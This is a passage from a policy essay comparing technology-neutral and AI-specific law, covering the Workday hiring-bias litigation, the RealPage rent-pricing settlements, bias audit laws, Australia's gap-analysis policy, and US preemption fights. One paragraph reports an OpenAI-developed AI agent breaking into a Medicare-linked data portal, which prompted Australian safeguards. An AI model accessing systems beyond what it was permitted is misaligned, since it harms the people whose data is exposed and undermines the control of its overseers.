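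The program's developers may not be able to explain a particular score either. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, attributes this to machine learning, in which a system finds its own statistical links between inputs and outputs through millions or billions of calculations that do not follow human logic. This makes disparate treatment much harder to prove, because a court has to find out why someone acted. It matters less for disparate impact, which a plaintiff can prove largely from results. General law therefore already has a doctrine suited to systems that nobody can explain, as long as their results can be obtained.

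### The vendor that hires nobody

The main defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, is a software supplier, not an employer that rejected Mobley. Workday says its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

In July 2024 the court allowed claims to proceed against Workday as an agent of those customers. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the judge worried companies could otherwise escape liability by handing their hiring decisions to somebody else, or to AI. The court added, in a passage quoted by Epstein Becker Green, that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The judge rejected the claims that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact.

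California's discrimination law reaches vendors even more directly. In June 2026 the judge held that Workday could be liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers were also liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the law can protect applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. Sellers notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, also holds employers responsible for bias in tools they buy.

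These rulings concern whether the plaintiffs may pursue their claims, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Still, the judge addressed the vendor's role by applying old rules about agents, without needing an AI statute.

### One system, thousands of plaintiffs

Software can make a group lawsuit easier. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley bring the age claim as a collective action, which meant he could notify other applicants over forty and invite them to join. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. The judge replied that they all challenged the same recommendation system, and that its effect on older people could be decided once for everyone. If 500 managers had each turned down older applicants for their own reasons, a court might have faced 500 separate disputes.

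More than 15,000 people joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify wider classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday now denies that there is one system. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it says that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. Of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, only 112 had enabled one of the features. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

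Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled a feature. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the declarations would look much the same even if the software had halved older people's chances. The argument about who was scored is stronger, and it concerns missing records.

### The tests that nobody outside may see

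Workday tests its products for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the results, but a magistrate judge denied the request in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had never submitted the data to a regulator. Workday did not waive the privilege by announcing publicly that it tests for bias.

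The plaintiffs also asked for applicants' data from Workday's customers. The judge refused that too, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. The plaintiffs had asked customers directly, and some had told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone involved to find a solution together. By November, Workday was arguing that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they had obtained did not include anyone's age.

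The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's EEO-1 reports, in which larger employers report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government, and to its documents for the office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own employees, so the judge thought these documents about its workforce could show what the company knew about disparities.

This doesn't show that the secret tests contain anything embarrassing or that Workday behaved improperly. A company that tests its product and asks its lawyers about the results is doing what one would want. But the law gives it a good reason to keep the results within the legal department, and Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to organise their tests in the same way. The documents that came out were created under reporting rules that apply to employers whether or not they use AI.

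A legal duty to test and to file the results with a regulator would probably change this, because it would remove two of the facts that supported Workday's claim to privilege. Companies would be testing to comply with the law, and a regulator would have a copy of the results.

### How rivals can share a pricing brain

Price-fixing raises a different problem, because competing landlords can use the same program without speaking to each other. RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024, and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025.

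The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of RealPage's products worked. The software collected confidential information from landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy. RealPage used this data to train models that predicted, for example, how likely a tenant was to renew. When a landlord ran the software, it recommended rents based partly on competitors' confidential data. Rules built into the software, which RealPage called guardrails, could then override the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

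A landlord with ten empty flats may consider cutting the rent from $2,000 to $1,900 for fear that the building opposite will cut first. If a pricing program has lease data showing that the other building's flats are filling at $2,000, it can recommend keeping the rent where it is. The landlord has then gained valuable information about a rival's pricing without the two contacting each other.

The department still had to identify an agreement. It argued that each landlord had made one with RealPage by licensing software that used shared data. It also argued that landlords understood that the likely effect was to align their prices. RealPage and landlords had used the phrase "a rising tide" to explain how prices would move. Antitrust law already recognizes the idea of competitors joining the same arrangement through a middleman, so the theory is respectable. But it depends on evidence of what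 the landlords understood, which is easier to find when people have described the expected effect in writing.

It is disputed whether the software raised rents. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, reports the government's allegation that one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting it. This is a single case, and we can't tell from it what the landlord would have charged without the software. RealPage says its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. Fortune (2025) adds that landlords are free to ignore the recommendations. The recommendations can still affect market rents if most landlords follow them.

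### A settlement full of technical detail

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its terms are highly specific to the technology, although the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890, names no technology.

| Part of the business | What the proposed settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | The program may use the owner's own data and public data, but not competitors' confidential data, with narrow exceptions |
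| Training the models | Confidential lease data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases |
| Geography | The existing supply and demand models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state |
| Limits on price changes | Limits must be the same for increases and cuts, and each landlord must choose its own |
| Accepting recommendations | Landlords must be free to reject a price, and must set their own conditions for accepting prices automatically |
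| Surveys and meetings | RealPage may not survey landlords for confidential data or host discussions of their pricing strategies |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that by up to 18 months. RealPage must also help with the case against the remaining landlords. It pays no fine and admits no wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

The distinction between calculating a rent and training a model makes sense, because last week's leases show what a competitor is doing now, while leases from two years ago mostly show how tenants behave. No legislator in 1890 could have written that rule, and a legislature today would find it hard to write one that suited rents, hotel rooms and airline seats equally well. The department says the terms depend on the facts of the rental industry and the software. Linford proposed a similar approach for copyright, with a technology-neutral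 definition of the wrong and a remedy that fits the particular technology.

Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement a sham. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Hepner argued that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. This is legally correct, since using public data is no defense for competitors who agree on a rent. It is less convincing as a criticism of the whole settlement, which also removes features that aligned prices. But the settlement still lets landlords run the same program on the same public listings, which may give them similar recommendations.

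The court had to approve the settlement after a period for public comment. The Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026) reports that the department received eight comments and still supported the terms. On 6 July 2026, the department proposed another settlement, with the property manager Willow Bridge, which still treated the court's entry of the RealPage judgment as a future event. RealPage had agreed to follow the terms in the meantime.

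The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge combines a software-specific rule with a technology-neutral one. It restricts "revenue management products", a term that covers software that generates rents but not general spreadsheets such as Excel. A separate clause bars Willow Bridge from exchanging confidential data with competitors by any means, including phone calls and shared spreadsheets, to set rents, so the company can't get round the software restriction by going back to Excel.

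Another landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million. A judge entered the judgment in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

General antitrust law has therefore produced detailed restrictions on the largest supplier within about 15 months of the federal lawsuit, but these settlements did not decide whether the department's theory is correct. Settlements also bind only those who sign them, whereas a statute can bind everyone. A legislature can draft one in two ways. It can forbid competitors in any industry to use a shared program as part of an agreement on prices, which mostly clarifies existing law and still requires proof of an agreement. Or it can forbid landlords to use software that pools their data to set rents, whether or not they agreed to anything. A ban on the software would be far easier to enforce because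 enforcers would not have to prove an agreement. But it would also cover software that lowered rents, and it would not cover other industries, such as hotels.

### Audits in New York and duties in Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using AI tools to help with hiring decisions unless the tools undergo a bias audit every year. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, contrasts the law's penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation with the city's enforcement, which the state comptroller audited in December 2025.

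An employer that skips the audit for 100 days risks up to $150,000 in penalties, but at a 1% chance of punishment the expected penalty is at most $1,500, which may well be less than the price of an audit. The chance could easily be that low. The audit rule was meant to make discrimination visible, but breaches of the rule can themselves be invisible, because an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer broke the law or doesn't use a tool that the law covers.

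Colorado's AI Act went further. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, describes the Act as it stood in September 2025. Organisations had a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination if they used AI to help make "high risk" decisions about employment, education, lending, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. They had to take a series of steps to reduce the risk of bias. Taking every step only created a presumption that the organisation had acted with reasonable care, which an opponent could rebut with evidence.

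Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thinks both laws are a mistake. Lyons argues that an applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed program. If only the program carries extra legal risk, employers will stick with the supervisor, who may be worse. Lyons also expects large companies to absorb the cost of testing and paperwork more easily than start-ups and charities. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues more broadly that the law should ban discrimination regardless of the technology used, and adds that it would be hard to read Colorado's definition of AI in a way that excludes a light switch.

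Lyons would accept a rule that using AI is no excuse. Utah has one in its consumer protection law, and Connecticut adopted one for discrimination claims, effective October 2026. Such rules impose little burden and are hard to object to, but they would not have helped Mobley much, because Workday isn't blaming the AI. It argues that its customers made the decisions and that the plaintiffs can't show that its AI scored them.

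Lyons's best argument is that people can test, audit and improve an AI system in ways that are generally impossible with a human being. The case for AI-specific duties starts from the same point. Applicants benefit from this advantage only if somebody tests the system and somebody else can check the results. Employers who know that a breach will almost never come to light have little reason to look for discrimination, even if it is banned. Herbosch, who rejects both the EU's broad AI Act and a freeze on state AI laws, recommends attaching narrow duties to existing law to keep documentation and make clear who is accountable. These duties don't add a new definition of discrimination, so they avoid the objection that a biased program and a biased supervisor should face the same rule.

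The objection about cost still applies to these rules. If an audit costs $20,000 a year, an employer with 10,000 applicants pays $2 per applicant, while an employer with 50 pays $400. A legislature could exempt small employers or let a vendor commission one audit for all its customers.

### An average can hide the damage

However, a single audit for many customers can miss discrimination. Sellers cites Stanford University research finding that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out particular groups. To see how, suppose the same program screens applicants for two employers, with 100 Black and 100 white applicants at each.

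| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

An auditor who looks only at the bottom row will find nothing wrong. But a Black applicant to Employer A has half the chance of a white applicant, and someone else's success at Employer B doesn't change that. A rule requiring audits therefore has to specify whose results the auditor compares, and for which jobs. Otherwise, a vendor can honestly pass an audit while its software does what the law forbids.

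This is also a reason not to let a clean audit protect a company from being sued. An audit is useful evidence, but a legislature that made it a complete defence would weaken the general law it was trying to support.

### Could the same duties cover human recruiters?

Much of what an auditor needs has nothing to do with AI. A legislature could require every employer above a certain size to record how many applicants of each group passed each stage of its hiring process, and to keep the records for several years. The duty would be the same for software, interviews and handwriting analysis, so an employer could not avoid it by dropping the software, and nobody would have to decide whether a tool counted as AI. Auditors could also use the records to check whether the software was worse than the managers it replaced, a comparison that Lyons and other critics say regulators ignore.

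Employers already file EEO-1 reports, which suggests that this is feasible. But the reports cover only the people who got jobs, not those who were turned away. Extending them to applicants would mean asking millions of people for their race, age and disability, which many would rather not tell a prospective employer. Differences in hiring rates are also hard to interpret when an employer has few applicants. If an employer interviews ten older and ten younger people and hires two of the older and four of the younger, the younger group's hiring rate is twice as high, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The duty would make sense for employers with many applicants, so a threshold based on the number of applicants would be more suitable than one based on technology.

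Some duties only work for software. An auditor can run the same CV through a program twice, changing only the name of the college, and see whether the score differs. The same test doesn't work on a manager, who will remember the CV from the first reading. Researchers can send matched pairs of fictitious applications to different employers, but that tests a labour market better than it tests one manager. The auditor also needs the version of the program that the employer was using at the time, with the employer's settings. A duty to preserve those has no human equivalent, so the law may as well specify the kind of software it covers.

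The most useful record in *Mobley* would have been a log of which software features scored which applicants and what score each feature gave. A duty to keep such a log could be technology-neutral, applying to any employer or vendor that scores applicants, including one whose interviewers write marks out of ten on a form. For software, keeping the log would add very little work, because the program has to calculate the score anyway.

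### What better records cannot fix

In hiring, then, plaintiffs mainly lack evidence. The judge in *Mobley* readily applied the ban on disparate impact to a program and the law of agency to its vendor. The plaintiffs ran into difficulty when they needed test results, applicants' ages and proof of who had been scored. Another statute banning discrimination by algorithm would not have given them that evidence.

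The prohibition may have one gap, which is unrelated to AI. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law. A higher court could later take up the question. If it sided with Workday, older applicants would lose that claim whether they were screened by a written test or a program, and Congress could restore it only by amending the age statute for everyone.

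Pricing is harder. The Sherman Act covers what RealPage's customers shared and understood, and good records would help to prove it. But if two landlords use separate programs that see only public rents, each program could learn that cutting rents gains nothing because the other always matches the cut within the hour. Rents could then stay high without any agreement, and even perfect logs of both programs would contain no evidence of one. The Act does not prohibit this, just as it has never prohibited competitors from watching each other closely and responding, but software may make the practice far more common. Extending the law to cover it would need great care, because a petrol station that matches a price cut across the road is also responding to a rival without any agreement, and that benefits drivers.

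## How have governments turned the preference for neutral rules into policy?

A legislature can examine gaps like those in hiring and pricing law one at a time, or it can first adopt a general policy on when it may write rules specific to AI. Australia has worked out such a policy in more detail than most countries, and its government has changed its approach more than once.

### Australia's guardrails

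In August 2024 Australia's industry department published ten voluntary safety standards, or "guardrails", for organisations that build or use AI, on matters such as testing models, planning for risks and being open about data. A month later the government proposed making a version of them compulsory for "high-risk" uses of AI, so a bank and a hospital would have had the same basic duties. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in July 2026 that the proposal followed two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, which had found existing laws inadequate. The proposal faded after Ed Husic, the minister behind it, lost the portfolio in May 2025.

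The Productivity Commission supported the guardrails as voluntary advice but opposed making them compulsory. It objected that the proposal ignored what existing law already did about each risk. The proposal would also have classed every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included ChatGPT. The guardrails regulated processes instead of outcomes, so a company could test and document its system as required and still hurt people. Makers of medical devices would also have had to meet similar requirements twice.

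The point about medical devices is fair, but a duty to test and keep records can make a general prohibition easier to enforce, as the *Mobley* case suggests. Some who wrote to the commission argued that existing law needed the guardrails for this reason. The commission answered that this "is not true for all laws", which does not rule out that it is true for some.

### How a gap analysis works

The method first appeared in the Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), a set of research papers that described many of AI's potential harms as "old wine in new bottles". One example concerned a fear, raised in Europe, that companies might use AI to generate inaudible sounds that keep lorry drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits the hours that lorry drivers may work, so the commission saw no need for a new rule. (The limit deals with the excessive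 driving, though not with someone who plays the sounds to a driver still within the legal hours.)

The commission proposed that officials work through these steps:

1. Identify how people already use AI, or are likely to use it in the immediate future.
2. Decide whether that use raises the risk of serious harm above the counterfactual.
3. Find out who can influence the risk, such as the developer, the business that deploys the system or the user.
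4. Check whether existing law deals with the risk, and if it doesn't, whether officials could enforce it better, clarify it or amend it.

Only if all of that fails should they consider a new law, and they should try a technology-neutral one first.

The alternative that officials compare an AI system with has to be realistic. They should compare a self-driving car with a safe, licensed human driver rather than a world with no road deaths. A patient in a remote town may be better off with an imperfect diagnostic program than with a doctor who has no help.

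The first step means that some people have to be hurt before the analysis can begin. The commission accepted this drawback. It thought regulating AI well "requires patience", because rules based on speculation would probably be too broad. Waiting is sensible when harms are only imagined, but a later law can't recall a fake nude that has already been shared.

In its final report of December 2025, the commission sorted the gaps that AI might open in the law and suggested a response to each.

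| What AI has done | Suggested response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created a harm, or made a rare one common | A new technology-neutral rule, if one is feasible | Sharing sexual deepfakes |
| Made it unclear whether old wording applies | Clarify the wording | Who counts as the "manufacturer" of an AI product |
| Increased a harm that the law clearly covers | Better enforcement or higher penalties, then perhaps a technology-specific law | Fraud |
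| Made it harder to establish who is liable | Depends on the circumstances | A system whose decisions nobody can explain |

The commission's advice on fraud is close to Easterbrook's view that cheaper copying called for more prosecutors, though the commission accepted that more enforcement might not be enough. It gave much less advice on liability. It said a full treatment was beyond the scope of its inquiry, and that the guardrails would solve some liability problems but not others. The difficulties in hiring and pricing were mostly liability problems, so the method helps least in the areas where general law has worked worst.

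### The medicines regulator's review

The commission's model for other agencies was a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia, including software that works as a medical device. In 2025 the regulator found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, but thought that the definitions of terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" might need amending. For example, if one company trains a general model and another adapts it to read scans, it may be unclear which is the manufacturer.

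The review dealt mainly with one statute and sorted its findings by whether they concerned legislation, regulations or guidance, so it was fairly easy to see which text needed attention. But many of the findings were only that more review and consultation were needed, which the regulator planned for 2025 and 2026. The commission suggested that other agencies say which harms they want to address, what changes they have in mind and who should do any further work.

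Unsurprisingly, this regulator found few gaps. Makers of medical devices already had to meet requirements much like the guardrails, so the regulator started with powers over the people who design the product. An agency that mostly waits for complaints could use the same template and reach a very different conclusion. A finding that medical law can cope with AI is therefore weak evidence that employment law can.

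### A last resort, except for cars

The commission recommended AI-specific regulation only after officials conclude that they can't adapt existing law sufficiently and that technology-neutral rules either aren't feasible or can't adequately reduce the risk.

The commission's example of a justified exception to neutral rules was Australia's design rules for imported cars. The government had decided that neutral rules would not do enough about vehicle defects. Its 2024 paper described how the design rules work alongside others. Manufacturers have to meet standards before they sell a car and may have to recall it afterwards, while drivers need a licence and can face prosecution for what they do on the road.

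Design rules make sense for cars partly because a buyer can't see that a brake is badly designed, and because a manufacturer repeats the same mistake in every car of that model. Some AI products are similar. Hundreds of employers may use the same hiring program, and applicants can't inspect it. If those are good reasons to regulate the design of cars, the exception could cover quite a lot of AI and may be less rare than "last resort" suggests. The exception's scope depends largely on when officials consider a risk adequately reduced, and the commission set no threshold for that.

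### Who pays while the reviews run

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney had responded to an earlier draft of the commission's report in *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (Davis, Sacher and Santow, 2025). The institute agreed that legislation should be technology-neutral by default and that gap analysis should guide reform. But it wanted a quick analysis of the areas of greatest risk rather than a survey of all Australian law, and it wanted the government to keep working on the guardrails at the same time. It also proposed "framework legislation" that would set default definitions and rules for high-risk AI, which other statutes could depart from. The institute and the commission therefore disagreed more about what should protect people in the meantime than about how to draft laws.

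Davis and colleagues thought that a few large companies, many with their tax affairs outside Australia, would probably collect most of the gains from AI, while smaller businesses, individuals and governments carried most of the risk. They objected that the commission had estimated AI's contribution to the economy at A$116 billion over ten years but had given no comparable figure for harm.

The institute's own estimate of the harm is weak, however. Australians lost just over A$2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by more than 25% in the first four months of 2025, an increase that press reports attributed to AI. The institute suggested an added cost of about A$500 million a year by attributing the whole increase to AI. But scam losses had fallen from A$2.7 billion in 2023 to the 2024 total while AI tools were already spreading. The true figure could be higher or lower, and these totals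 are not enough to determine which.

Their other main example was Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded repayments from people on welfare. The government expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it led to A$2.4 billion in payouts to those affected. As the institute acknowledged, Robodebt used a fairly crude algorithm, not AI. A law limited to AI would have missed it, so Robodebt is a better argument for a neutral rule on automated decisions than for AI guardrails.

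Many unions, children's charities and digital rights groups also wanted dedicated legislation, often because AI was developing quickly. A research centre on automated decision-making told the commission that the complexity and opacity of AI systems made existing laws "extremely difficult" to apply. Business groups mostly preferred to wait for the gap analyses, though one industry association complained that the long uncertainty over new rules was already discouraging investment.

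The commission replied that guardrails designed before the gap analyses could not have fitted properly with other laws. This is a good reason not to rush a detailed statute for the whole economy, but a weaker reason to reject a small interim duty, such as keeping records or reporting serious incidents. Such a duty would also have given the reviewers better evidence.

### What happened after the National AI Plan

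The Australian Government adopted most of the commission's approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which dropped the guardrails. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, relies on "largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and leaves each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. Regulators report gaps to a new AI Safety Institute, which tests models and advises the government. The Treasury had already finished its review of consumer law and found that Australians had the same protection for AI products as for traditional ones, with only minor points to clarify.

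Seven months later, ministers announced the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They promised a digital duty of care, which would make companies design their services to be safe, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. They also said they would consult on privacy reform and consider consumer law options for AI agents that shop on people's behalf and for surveillance pricing, where a shop uses personal data to set each customer's price.

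Fraser pointed out that most of these were old plans. The inquiry into Robodebt had recommended a framework for automated decisions in July 2023, and the government had committed to the duty of care in late 2024. Fraser also found it hard to see why consumer law had become a priority when the Treasury had just found it basically fit for AI. One possible explanation is that the Treasury asked whether consumer law applies to AI, and a law can apply to surveillance pricing without forbidding it. People doing a gap analysis can only find gaps in protection against things they already regard as harms.

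*Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes a new privacy rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026. An organisation covered by the Privacy Act must state in its privacy policy if it has arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. The duty applies even if a person reviews the output. Because the rule refers to a computer program rather than AI, it also covers simple formulas like the one behind Robodebt. The government has also released draft bills on privacy and the duty of care.

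The largest change of 2026 came in response to an incident in June, when an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the break-in until September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new regulator and compulsory safeguards for companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and notify the government quickly of incidents. The government expects to legislate in early 2027.

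Breaking into a computer is an old offence, but it is hard to apply when the company that built the agent may not have intended a break-in. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. A review for the government suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop the models they develop from doing harm. The gap was therefore in liability, on which the commission had offered little guidance.

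Within a year of deciding to rely on existing law, Australia was planning AI-specific legislation, though only for a small group of companies. The plan may well satisfy the commission's last-resort test, but ministers announced it after an embarrassing breach, not because a gap analysis had recommended it. Davis and colleagues had warned in 2025 that costly failures would lead to reactive regulation.

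### The American attempt to suspend state laws

Australian officials prefer neutral rules but can make exceptions whenever they find a good enough reason. In the United States, some members of Congress wanted to use the distinction between AI laws and general laws to limit what the states could enforce.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. It exempted requirements in generally applicable laws that treated comparable systems without AI the same way. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version that exempted some kinds of law, including laws on child safety and on people's rights in their own voice and likeness, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden"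 on AI.

Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole provision. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. We can't infer from the vote what senators thought of the distinction between AI laws and general ones.

President Trump took up the cause in an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can cancel a state law, so the order also asked for draft legislation to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for some subjects, such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI. A state law on chatbots for children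 could therefore survive even though it names AI.

Congress returned to the idea in 2026. In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By September, senators were negotiating a different bill, which would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

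None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible.

### Which laws are "generally applicable"?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice in a clause that doesn't name AI. The act defines a voice to include a simulation, so someone who publishes an imitation of a singer without permission can be liable whether it came from a computer or a human impressionist. A separate clause, which also doesn't name AI, covers anyone who distributes an algorithm, tool or other technology whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

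Under the House's wording, the rule on imitated voices would almost certainly have survived, because it applies to human mimics as well as software. The clause on tools would probably have survived too, because it would also cover older software that spliced recorded syllables together.

The clause on tools would have been much less safe under the Cruz–Blackburn wording. Hardly anyone sells syllable-splicing software, so the clause applies almost entirely to AI companies. A court could have called that a disproportionate burden, or it could have found the burden proportionate because AI companies make nearly all the tools that cause this harm. Both readings are reasonable, so the act's survival would have depended on which one the judge preferred.

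The June 2026 draft would instead have raised the question of whether the conduct was "related to AI development." Publishing an imitation has little to do with developing AI, but supplying a voice-cloning program might have counted if the supplier had also built the model.

A law with general wording can therefore still affect one technology in particular, as it did for Canadian broadcasters with digital equipment. Whether a law counted as generally applicable depended mainly on how it treated comparable systems under the House's text, while the Senate compromise also took into account who bore the burden. A promise to spare generally applicable laws doesn't commit lawmakers to much until they say which test they will use.

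### Traffic laws are specific too

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has defended preemption by arguing that states would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and other wrongs, which would still protect people from the misuse of AI. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the objection that states have specific traffic laws and don't rely only on a general duty not to hurt people when they regulate cars.

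The objection that specific laws are normal is correct, and the history of phone use while driving supports it. If Congress had barred states in 1999 from naming devices in their driving laws, the general driving offences would have remained, and police would have found them just as hard to prove.

But traffic law also includes many rules that apply to any vehicle, such as speed limits. The analogy shows that a state may sometimes need a specific rule, but not that any particular AI law is good. It also doesn't address the complaint about fifty different sets of rules. A driver who crosses a state line can adjust to a new speed limit, while a company may find it expensive to adjust one AI model to every state.

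Cato's defence works best for wrongs that victims notice and courts can readily deal with, which makes it a poor fit for discrimination by software. The House's 2025 wording would probably have blocked New York City's audit rule, because that rule applies only to automated hiring tools. The general ban on discrimination would still have protected applicants, but they would have lost one of the few rules meant to produce evidence of discrimination.

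### Britain's reliance on its regulators

In a policy paper of March 2023, the British government decided not to pass a general AI law. It published five principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields using powers they already had. Most of the laws these regulators enforce are not specific to AI.

Britain's approach resembles Australia's plan and depends just as heavily on regulators having the staff and powers to act. It can also divide responsibility among regulators. A company that sells hiring software in Britain may answer to one regulator about personal data and another about discrimination, and neither has the job of checking whether the software works.

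The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but no government bill followed. The Productivity Commission correctly counted Britain among countries with AI legislation before parliament, but this was only a private member's bill in the House of Lords, and by December 2025 it had not reached its second reading, the first main debate. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first.

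Parliament has passed narrower rules without a fixed policy on whether to mention AI. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, for example, mentions AI in its online safety provisions but not in its ban on nudifying tools.

### A habit, a burden of proof and a legal condition

In Britain, neutrality is largely a drafting habit. Parliament usually describes the conduct rather than the technology, but it can name AI whenever that seems useful, and nobody can challenge a statute for naming it. This risks some inconsistency, which Parliament can correct by amending the law.

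The Productivity Commission prefers neutral rules and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants an AI-specific one. They have to show that general law can't deal with the harm, and the rule is rejected if the evidence is missing. This is a reasonable way to filter out laws that politicians propose because AI is in the news, but the burden is heaviest for harms that leave little evidence, such as a biased score that applicants never see. A government could make the test fairer by setting deadlines for its reviews and giving regulators the power to collect the missing information, so that victims aren't left unprotected because nobody investigated.

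Preemption would make neutrality a legal condition for state rules. A state could carefully analyse its laws, find a real gap and still be unable to enforce the rule needed to fill it. Congress had already imposed a similar condition in E-SIGN, which stops states from favouring one signature technology, but E-SIGN also supplied a federal rule to replace any state law it displaced. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without supplying a comparable federal rule.

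Making neutrality a legal condition also changes how legislators write rules. To protect its audit rule from a preemption law, New York City could extend the rule to every employer that scores applicants, including a small firm that marks a spelling test by hand. The broader rule might be an improvement if human scoring also needs checking. If it doesn't, the city would be imposing audits on employers it had no reason to worry about, only to make its law neutral.

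## How can a legislature decide, and how should it write a special rule?

A legislature that is free to name AI in a statute still has to decide when that would help. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has categorized the problems that new technology causes for law, and so have Crootof and Ard. Their categories are useful because the remedy depends on the problem, and lawmakers often start drafting before they have identified it.

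### Four complaints about outdated law

People who complain that the law has fallen behind technology may mean any of four things, according to Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*:

1. A technology makes something possible that needs its own law. Once doctors could fertilise human eggs outside the body, governments had to decide whether to allow it.
2. Nobody is sure how existing law applies. Lawyers once argued over whether computer software was a physical good that a state could tax.
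3. An existing rule covers too much or too little. American disability law protected people with an impairment, but probably not a healthy person whose genetic test showed a high risk of disease.
4. A rule has become obsolete.

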